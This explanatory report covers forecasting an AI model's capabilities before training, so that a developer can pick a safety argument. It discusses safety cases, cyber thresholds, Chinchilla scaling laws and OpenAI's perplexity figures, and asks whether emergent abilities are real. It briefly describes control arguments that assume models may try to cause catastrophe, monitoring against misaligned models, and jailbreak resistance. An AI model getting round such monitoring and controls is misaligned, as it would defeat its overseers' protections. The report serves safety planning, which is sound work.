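# Forecasting a model's capabilities before training to choose its safety argument

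## The decision before a training run and the terms it needs

Capability forecasting means estimating what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, before its developer trains it or at least before the developer finishes testing it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, want these estimates for commercial reasons, because a large training run is expensive and they want to know what capabilities it will produce. They also want them for safety reasons, because a developer may have to argue to its own board or to a regulator that a new model will not cause serious harm, and the arguments it can make depend on how capable the model turns out to be.

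Suppose a developer is planning its largest training run so far. Its current model is poor at breaking into computer systems, and it failed hacking exercises even after engineers trained it specifically to do them. The company released the model on the argument that it is too weak to help anyone with a serious cyberattack. The simplest plan for the next model is to run the same exercises and make the same argument, which works if that model fails too. If it succeeds, the argument no longer holds once the results come in, and the company needs another one based on monitoring, restricted access and hardened security, which someone has to build and test first. The company would therefore like to know before training whether the next model will succeed at the exercises.

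### Safety cases and their arguments

Such an argument, once written out, is called a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Developers in these industries used to show that a system was safe by following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether following rules made them examine safety as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

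A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In the example that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope describes a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), and an interface open to anyone with a free account. FLOP are the usual unit of training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

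Many definitions of a safety case mention only deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case may also inform the decision to begin a training run. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wanted the conclusion, ideally, to be a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. A safety case for the decision to train has to rely on forecasting, because there is no model to test before training.

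Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. Testers devise proxy tasks, meaning safer exercises that a model would have to master before it could do the dangerous thing, and show that the model fails them even after training aimed at those tasks.
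- Control: the developer concedes that an unrestricted model might do harm, and claims that the measures around it, such as monitoring, prevent this. Testers assume that some users and some models are trying their best to cause a catastrophe, and show that they cannot get past the measures.
- Trustworthiness: the developer concedes that the model could cause a catastrophe and claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is its behaviour across many circumstances, together with reasons to expect the same behaviour after release, when it will meet inputs that nobody tried.
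- Deference: the developer relies on AI advisers that judge another system to be safe. It must first show that the advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models grow more powerful. The biggest difference is between inability and the later arguments, which all start from the premise that the model is, or may be, dangerous. In practice developers combine these later arguments. For example, a company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests and also monitors for misuse is relying on both trustworthiness and control. This combination is often called a safeguard argument, in which the developer claims that protections around a capable model keep the risk acceptable.

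An inability argument also requires more than a failed test. Clymer and colleagues require that the model remain incapable throughout deployment, while people modify it and write new software around it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and for further training that uses more than 10% of the original compute. A model just under the danger line on release day would not meet this standard, so the forecaster has to predict whether the model will be below the line by a large enough margin.

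### Thresholds and branches

The danger line is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the twelve company policies then published and found such thresholds in nine. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, for some domains. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

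OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The table compares them with the kinds of argument above. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

| Cyber level | What the model can do | What the developer must argue | Main evidence |
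|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | Less than the abilities in the next row | Inability | Scores on dangerous-capability tests, from a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best available scaffolding |
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | Safeguards are sufficient before release, and before large-scale use inside the company | Resistance to jailbreaks, performance of monitoring, security controls, tests for misaligned behaviour |
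| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards are sufficient while the model is still in development | Evidence of the same kinds, but in hand before development goes further |

OpenAI's reports follow the same division. The company compiles test results into a Capabilities Report, which can be enough on its own if the model stays below High. If the model reaches High, the company also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each to a protection, and estimates the remaining risk. Capability evidence can't replace the Safeguards Report, because hacking scores don't measure how well the monitoring works.

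A developer that does not know which capability level its model will reach can prepare more than one safety case. Each version, called an assurance branch, covers one possible level, so the cyber thresholds above give three branches. The inability branch mostly needs tests, but the Critical branch has a longer lead time because it needs a secured training environment, which is of little use if it is ready only after training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a late discovery. After a few days of evaluations in August 2026, the company could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were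 still on hold.

A developer may also have no adequate safety argument for the capabilities it forecasts. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet written its standard for Critical safeguards, and its guideline was to halt further development until it had. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes much further, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects real safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under commercial pressure. Buhl and colleagues concede that reliable assurance for much more dangerous systems still needs significant research. If Westover is right, developers need the forecast at least as much as they would if they could write an adequate safety case, because a forecast that the model will cross a threshold gives them a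 reason to delay the run.

### What the developer knows, and when

Before training, the developer has a compute budget, training data and a recipe, meaning the network's design and the planned sequence of training methods. It also has its earlier models, with their test scores, safety cases and safeguards, many of which it can reuse.

Before training, a developer does not know exactly how well the new model will predict text, or which abilities will come with that skill. Some abilities may show no sign in smaller models. Later stages of the training recipe may change while the first is running. Outsiders will keep finding better prompts and scaffolding after release, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A proxy task may also be a poor measure of the danger.

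These unknowns shrink in stages, and there are four moments at which a forecast can inform a decision.

Before pretraining (the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text), the developer can only extrapolate the model's capabilities, but it can still shrink the run, postpone it or move it to a more secure cluster. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes one such postponement, a six-week delay by Anthropic to the pretraining of new frontier models. Anthropic said the decision was unconnected with any security incident.

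During pretraining, the developer can compare the model's progress with the prediction and test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. A forecast made at this point relies partly on measurements, but much of the budget may already be spent.

The third moment comes before reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which often involve writing code and using tools. By now the developer knows how well the model predicts text but must guess what the rewards will add. This moment matters because harm can occur during the training run. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues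 a frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as a distant goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. The company also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release.

The developer makes the last forecast after training but before full testing. Automated tests are quick, but expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out harmful behaviour) and laboratory studies of biological risk take far longer, so the developer forecasts what these slower tests will find. This is the easiest of the four forecasts to get right, but the least useful for the Critical branch, because that branch's safeguards should already have been running.

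### What a useful forecast contains

A forecast that the next model will be "20% better" does not help anyone choose a branch. The developer needs a probability for each threshold. Suppose its forecasters put the chance of reaching at least High in cybersecurity at 90% and the chance of reaching Critical at 25%. (The numbers are invented.) Any model that reaches Critical has also passed High, so the chances of the three branches follow by subtraction:

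- inability: 1 − P(at least High) = 10%
- High: P(at least High) − P(Critical) = 65%
- Critical: P(Critical) = 25%

These probabilities are about capability, whereas the one-in-ten-million figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a probability of harm. A model that is certain to reach High could still meet that target if its safeguards were good enough.

The developer needs such a set for every risk domain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Capability levels with the same name can also require different safeguards in different domains. In the *Preparedness Framework*, High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. In biology and chemistry, it also requires protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it requires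 both, plus protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use.

The chance that a model stays below its capability thresholds in every domain depends on how the domains are related. Suppose a developer hopes to rely on inability in three domains, each with an 80% chance of staying below its threshold. If the domains were independent, the chance that all three stay below would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. It would be 80% if they always crossed their thresholds together, and 40% if no two ever did. Because all three depend on the same training budget, independence is a doubtful assumption, and a careful forecaster states how the domains are likely to move together.

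### From budget to branch

Nobody can read these probabilities straight off a compute budget. Forecasters get there through intermediate quantities, of which the first is loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Loss is its average error on text held back from training:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(actual next token)

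where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e^L, which for this model is 4: it does as well as someone choosing at random among four equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the result of a larger one, most often its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of programming problems. Post-training is everything the developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. With these terms the route from a budget to a safety argument has five links:

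1. From the training budget to the loss, by a scaling law.
2. From the loss to scores on benchmarks. Some methods skip the loss and work from the published scores of existing models.
3. From the scores of the freshly pretrained model to those of the finished one, after post-training and with good prompts and tools.
4. From the finished model's scores to a capability level, which requires a judgement about what the tests stand for.
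5. From the probabilities of the levels to a choice of which assurance branches to prepare.

The first four links combine by the ordinary rule for chained probabilities:

P(level | budget) = Σ P(level | final scores) × P(final scores | early scores) × P(early scores | loss) × P(loss | budget)

where the sum runs over every possible loss and every possible set of scores. Doubt at any link spreads the final answer over more branches, so a very exact prediction of loss can still leave a developer unsure which argument it will need. The formula also assumes that each quantity depends only on the one before it, which is false in at least one place. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its successive models and has proposed the measure, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared limits on capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,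 read the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credited nearly all of the company's progress in between to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Outsiders cannot check the values, as InfoCom notes, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes the main point himself: perplexity misses improvements that come from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore belong on different branches, and the developer has to forecast the effect of post-training separately.

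## Predicting loss from the training budget

Forecasts of loss usually start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They worked at DeepMind, and the formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model they trained to test their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss of the finished pretraining run.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
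- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It is above zero because many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and no model can know which one the writer chose.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
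- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

A second approximation, C ≈ 6ND, relates the compute budget C to N and D. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model. With a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore train on less text, and Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the loss formula mainly to find the best balance between the two.

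### A worked example

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28
 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of the predicted loss is the floor, and a bigger budget can reduce only the other two terms, which together come to about 0.25. With a hundred times the compute, split so that the model and the data each grow tenfold, those terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is about 1.81.

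In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI reconstructed the original paper's data from its plots and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published coefficients did not fit these data and disagreed with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team probably ran fewer than 500.

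Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The software that searched for the best coefficients had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its results too much. Small rounding errors matter here because these numbers are exponents. Rounding β to two decimal places can move it by up to 0.005, which changes the data term by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

The re-fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table compares the two sets of coefficients on three runs.

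| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The 2022 forecast of the largest run's loss, 1.814 before rounding, is slightly below the re-fitted minimum of 1.817. If the re-fit is right, no training budget would be large enough to reach the forecast loss with that data and recipe.

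### Fitting the curve on small runs

To make its own forecast, a developer trains many small models with different values of N and D. Other settings also affect the loss, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) therefore keeps only the lowest loss for each pair of N and D and fits the formula to those values.

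The fit itself is a search for the five coefficients that best match the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised

Σ Huber(log predicted loss − log measured loss)

over all runs. The Huber function squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single failed run has less influence on the curve. The developer then puts the planned N and D into the fitted formula and reads off the loss.

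The same coefficients give the best split of a budget. Minimising L while holding 6ND equal to C gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out why this leads to a simple rule. In practice α and β are nearly equal, so both exponents are close to one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. For Chinchilla it was 20. Along this best path the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the re-fitted exponents, ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

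A developer could leave N and D out and fit a curve to the lowest loss it found at each budget. This takes fewer runs because the experiments need to cover fewer combinations of model size and data. But the curve only forecasts the loss of runs that use the best split of the budget between size and data, and a developer may prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run after release.

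Researchers usually check the accuracy of such forecasts with a backtest, in which they fit the formula to smaller runs and compare its predictions with the results of larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) did this with several collections of training runs. In one collection, Farseer, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as high on the most distant runs as on runs inside the fitted range. Fitting the formula to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and data amounts quadrupled the error on the distant runs. A modified formula was much more accurate than Chinchilla's when fitted to the L-shaped part, but hardly more accurate when fitted to the full grid. For distant forecasts, the choice of experiments may therefore matter as much as the choice of formula.

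*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) judges the Chinchilla formula a poor predictive model, and finds that it does worse as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. A formula that mispredicts the loss can still be good for dividing compute between N and D, because an error that affects all the options equally does not change which is best.

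Small runs over a narrow range of sizes also can't easily distinguish a steep loss curve with a high floor from a shallow one with a low floor, because the two separate only at larger sizes. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects this kind of problem with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where very different models fit the same data about equally well. A careful forecaster would keep every set of coefficients that fits acceptably and report the range of losses they predict.

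### What breaks the extrapolation

The coefficients are specific to one body of training text, one network design and one training method. If the developer changes any of these for the large run, the old curve may no longer apply.

New data is the simplest case. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted its own formula for C4, a public collection of web text, because Hoffmann and colleagues had given no coefficients for it. That fit has a floor of about 1.87. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, it predicts a loss of about 2.02, against 1.97 from the re-fit on the original data. The two datasets differ in how hard they are to predict, so the gap doesn't show which model is more capable.

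Data can also affect the best split, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula put the best size at 40 billion parameters on their own web text, while another of their methods gave 73 billion on C4. These estimates differ in method as well as data. With the re-fitted coefficients, the formula gives about 72 billion for the original data, so the faulty fit may explain nearly all of the difference.

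A new architecture can make the parameter count N ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts network, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the developer has to decide whether N counts all of them or only the active ones. A curve fitted to ordinary networks may not hold for either count. The developer can instead fit a new curve to small models trained with the new design.

Some improvements barely show in small models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts might help as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by four at 10^25. Suppose a developer measures the 1.1 and assumes that it holds at every scale. At 10^25 FLOP, with 20 tokens per parameter and the re-fitted Chinchilla coefficients, it would expect the change to lower the loss by about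 0.002, roughly a tenth of the true reduction of about 0.021. Underestimating the gain is worse for safety than overestimating it, because the finished model would be better than the one the developer had prepared for.

### OpenAI's published losses

Outsiders can rarely check any of this on frontier models, because developers treat their losses as trade secrets. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity (another name for the loss L) of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on.

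GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, therefore fell from 2.7 to about 2.2. These losses are all far below the Chinchilla figures, but the test data are different, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

Pachocki matched these levels with abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He wrote that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal, he said groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76.

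Pachocki stressed that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, does not know what they will be, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. By both accounts, a forecaster who correctly predicted 0.76 would not have known from that figure to expect new mathematics.

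Even in hindsight, losses match abilities only loosely. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused them. OpenAI was improving many things over the same years, so loss would have fallen as ability rose even if one didn't cause the other. Pachocki nonetheless thinks loss is a reliable enough measure to propose industry-wide limits on it.

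### Disputes over the measurements

The first dispute is about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and critics worry that the chart does not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a passage contains. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 100 and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 1.00. If a new tokenizer cuts it into 90 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to 1.11, even though the model predicts the passage just as well. A switch like this could have hidden real progress after GPT-4.

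*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that differences in tokenization changed perplexity by up to 21.6% across 19 models from five families. A rise of that size adds about 0.2 to the log-perplexity, roughly as much as OpenAI's figures fell between GPT-3.5 and 0.8. This is the largest effect in a comparison of different families on Wikipedia text, so it is a poor guide to how OpenAI's own change of tokenizer affected its results on code. Still, it shows that losses should not be compared across tokenizers without a correction. One solution is to divide the total error by the number of bytes in the passage, which is the same for every model.

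The test data are a second source of doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible. OpenAI tested every model on the same data, so an unrepresentative sample would affect neighbouring models similarly and is unlikely to produce a sudden steep fall by itself. A change in the training data is a more plausible cause. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers adjust. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models' loss on code would have dropped faster than their loss on other text.

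In the only outside comparison, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is direct because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and its model has the same tokenizer. The result is also weak evidence that a low score does not depend on OpenAI's own training data. But Suleyman called this access a special case and said that comparisons between other companies might need a per-byte measure and different test sets.

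### The sudden fall in 2026

The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model for which the formula predicts a lower loss. Starting with GPT-5.3, the loss dropped quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

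A forecaster who extended the earlier line at the start of 2026 would have expected the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 to take about 2.7 years, but at the faster rate that followed, it takes less than five months. Pachocki expects the next unknown abilities at 0.70, so a developer using the earlier line could have postponed work on safeguards that it needed within months.

These lines plot loss against the date instead of compute, though, so they are not scaling laws. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Forecasters need that version because without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the coefficients changed in 2026 or the company simply trained much larger models.

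LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the fall. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all that research together, using computing power that was already available. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another. Gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote to Pachocki's post, attributing the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to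 the automation of its research.

If that is right, the formula could have held throughout, and the surprise came from its inputs. OpenAI knew its own compute plans and could test the new methods on small models, so it was much better placed to foresee the fall than anyone relying on dates. The quiet years show that a forecast can also be too optimistic. A curve fitted to successful small runs predicts a large run's loss only if that run also succeeds, and OpenAI apparently went two years without managing a successful large run. A full forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that the run fails.

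Even a developer with every internal figure doesn't know the lowest possible loss on the test data. Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of the measure's weaknesses, which includes this one. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches that minimum, and each small gain to represent a larger leap in intelligence.

The floor also determines how much compute a further reduction in loss needs. Suppose a developer wants to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 by scaling alone, and the re-fitted Chinchilla exponents apply to its models. With a hypothetical floor of 0.4, the loss above the floor has to fall from 0.36 to 0.30, which takes about 2.8 times the compute. With a hypothetical floor of 0.6, it has to fall from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes about 14 times the compute. A developer can estimate the floor from its own small runs, but the two Chinchilla fits gave floors of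 1.69 and 1.82 even though they used largely the same experiments.

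## Abilities that appeared without warning

A developer that has predicted its next model's loss still has to work out which abilities the model will have. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued that nobody can predict specific abilities. They pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models get larger, while performance on a particular task can stay close to zero through several model sizes and then rise steeply.

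A model's loss can improve predictably while a specific ability appears suddenly, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 0.1, its average loss would fall by about 0.00003, which is far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

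Ganguli and colleagues gave addition as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Its small versions scored below 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. These abilities are harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones could appear the same way, and that tests on smaller models would not reveal them.

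### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. To identify them, they looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

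Jason Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection contributed by many researchers, by hand and classified 67 as emergent. Of these, 25 first appeared in GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and the other 42 appeared only in PaLM, a later Google model. A separate list that Wei published the same year had 137 abilities. The label involves some judgement. Wei and colleagues listed a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table among those that improve smoothly, while later critics of emergence used the same task as an example of a published emergent ability.

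Two of these abilities appeared at very different scales. Three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in the GPT-3 family at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, with 13 billion parameters. Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took about a hundred times as much compute. The largest GPT-3, trained with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing on that test. OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's researchers knew their model well and had thought about why it failed, yet they did not foresee that eight times the compute would be enough.

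The scale at which an ability appears can also change. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. They also found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic supplied some of the first examples, but a relatively low share of BIG-Bench's mathematical tasks were emergent, so a forecaster could not simply watch one type of task more closely.

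### All-or-nothing scores

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Their explanation starts from the loss. A model with a loss of L on a token gave the right token a probability p = e^(−L). Now suppose that a task has k steps and the grader gives a point only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently,

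P(whole task right) = p^k = e^(−kL)

A steady fall in L then produces a score that stays near zero for a long time before rising. The table shows this effect for tasks of 5 and 30 steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Expected mistakes in 30 steps | All 5 steps right | All 30 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6.0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 59% | 4% |
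| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |

Counting mistakes would show steady progress down the table, but recording only complete successes on the 30-step task would show almost no progress and then a sudden jump. A small test makes the jump look sharper. With a 0.80 chance of success on each step, the model completes the long task about once in 800 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 problems.

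Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the tokens that had to change to correct each answer, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities. In one case, they counted how many pictures a network could reconstruct with an error below a fixed cutoff, which made a smooth fall in error look like a sudden new ability.

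The BIG-Bench analysis relied mostly on published results. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent cases that Wei had annotated. Exact String Match gives a point only if the whole output is identical to the expected answer. Multiple Choice Grade gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two rules, because widely used rules will account for more cases of any kind. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and most of its rules showed no emergence.

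Gaps between model sizes can have a similar effect. The Gopher family had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold difference in compute. Its MMLU score may have risen gradually across that range, but a plot with only those two points would look the same if the score had jumped suddenly.

### Whether a smoother measure would have helped

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but they could not tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise. On three tasks where models write out an answer, the jump also remained under scoring rules that give partial credit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues simulated two such rules,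 BLEU and ROUGE, and found that scores under both fell sharply after a small rise in the error rate per token.

Sudden gains on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain away, since the model makes a single choice rather than a long chain of steps. On three such tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss fell on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Larger models made less extreme predictions, which improves the average loss without helping them tell right from wrong. The two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so the evidence is thin, but it shows that a smooth measure can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

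Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some previously claimed cases of emergence appear to be mirages, but that others might be genuine. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

A smooth measure helps a developer plan a training run only if someone chose it beforehand and recorded it on the smaller models. This is easy for addition, where every digit has a known right answer. It is harder for breaking into a computer network, because there are many possible routes and the model may not take the steps that testers chose to score.

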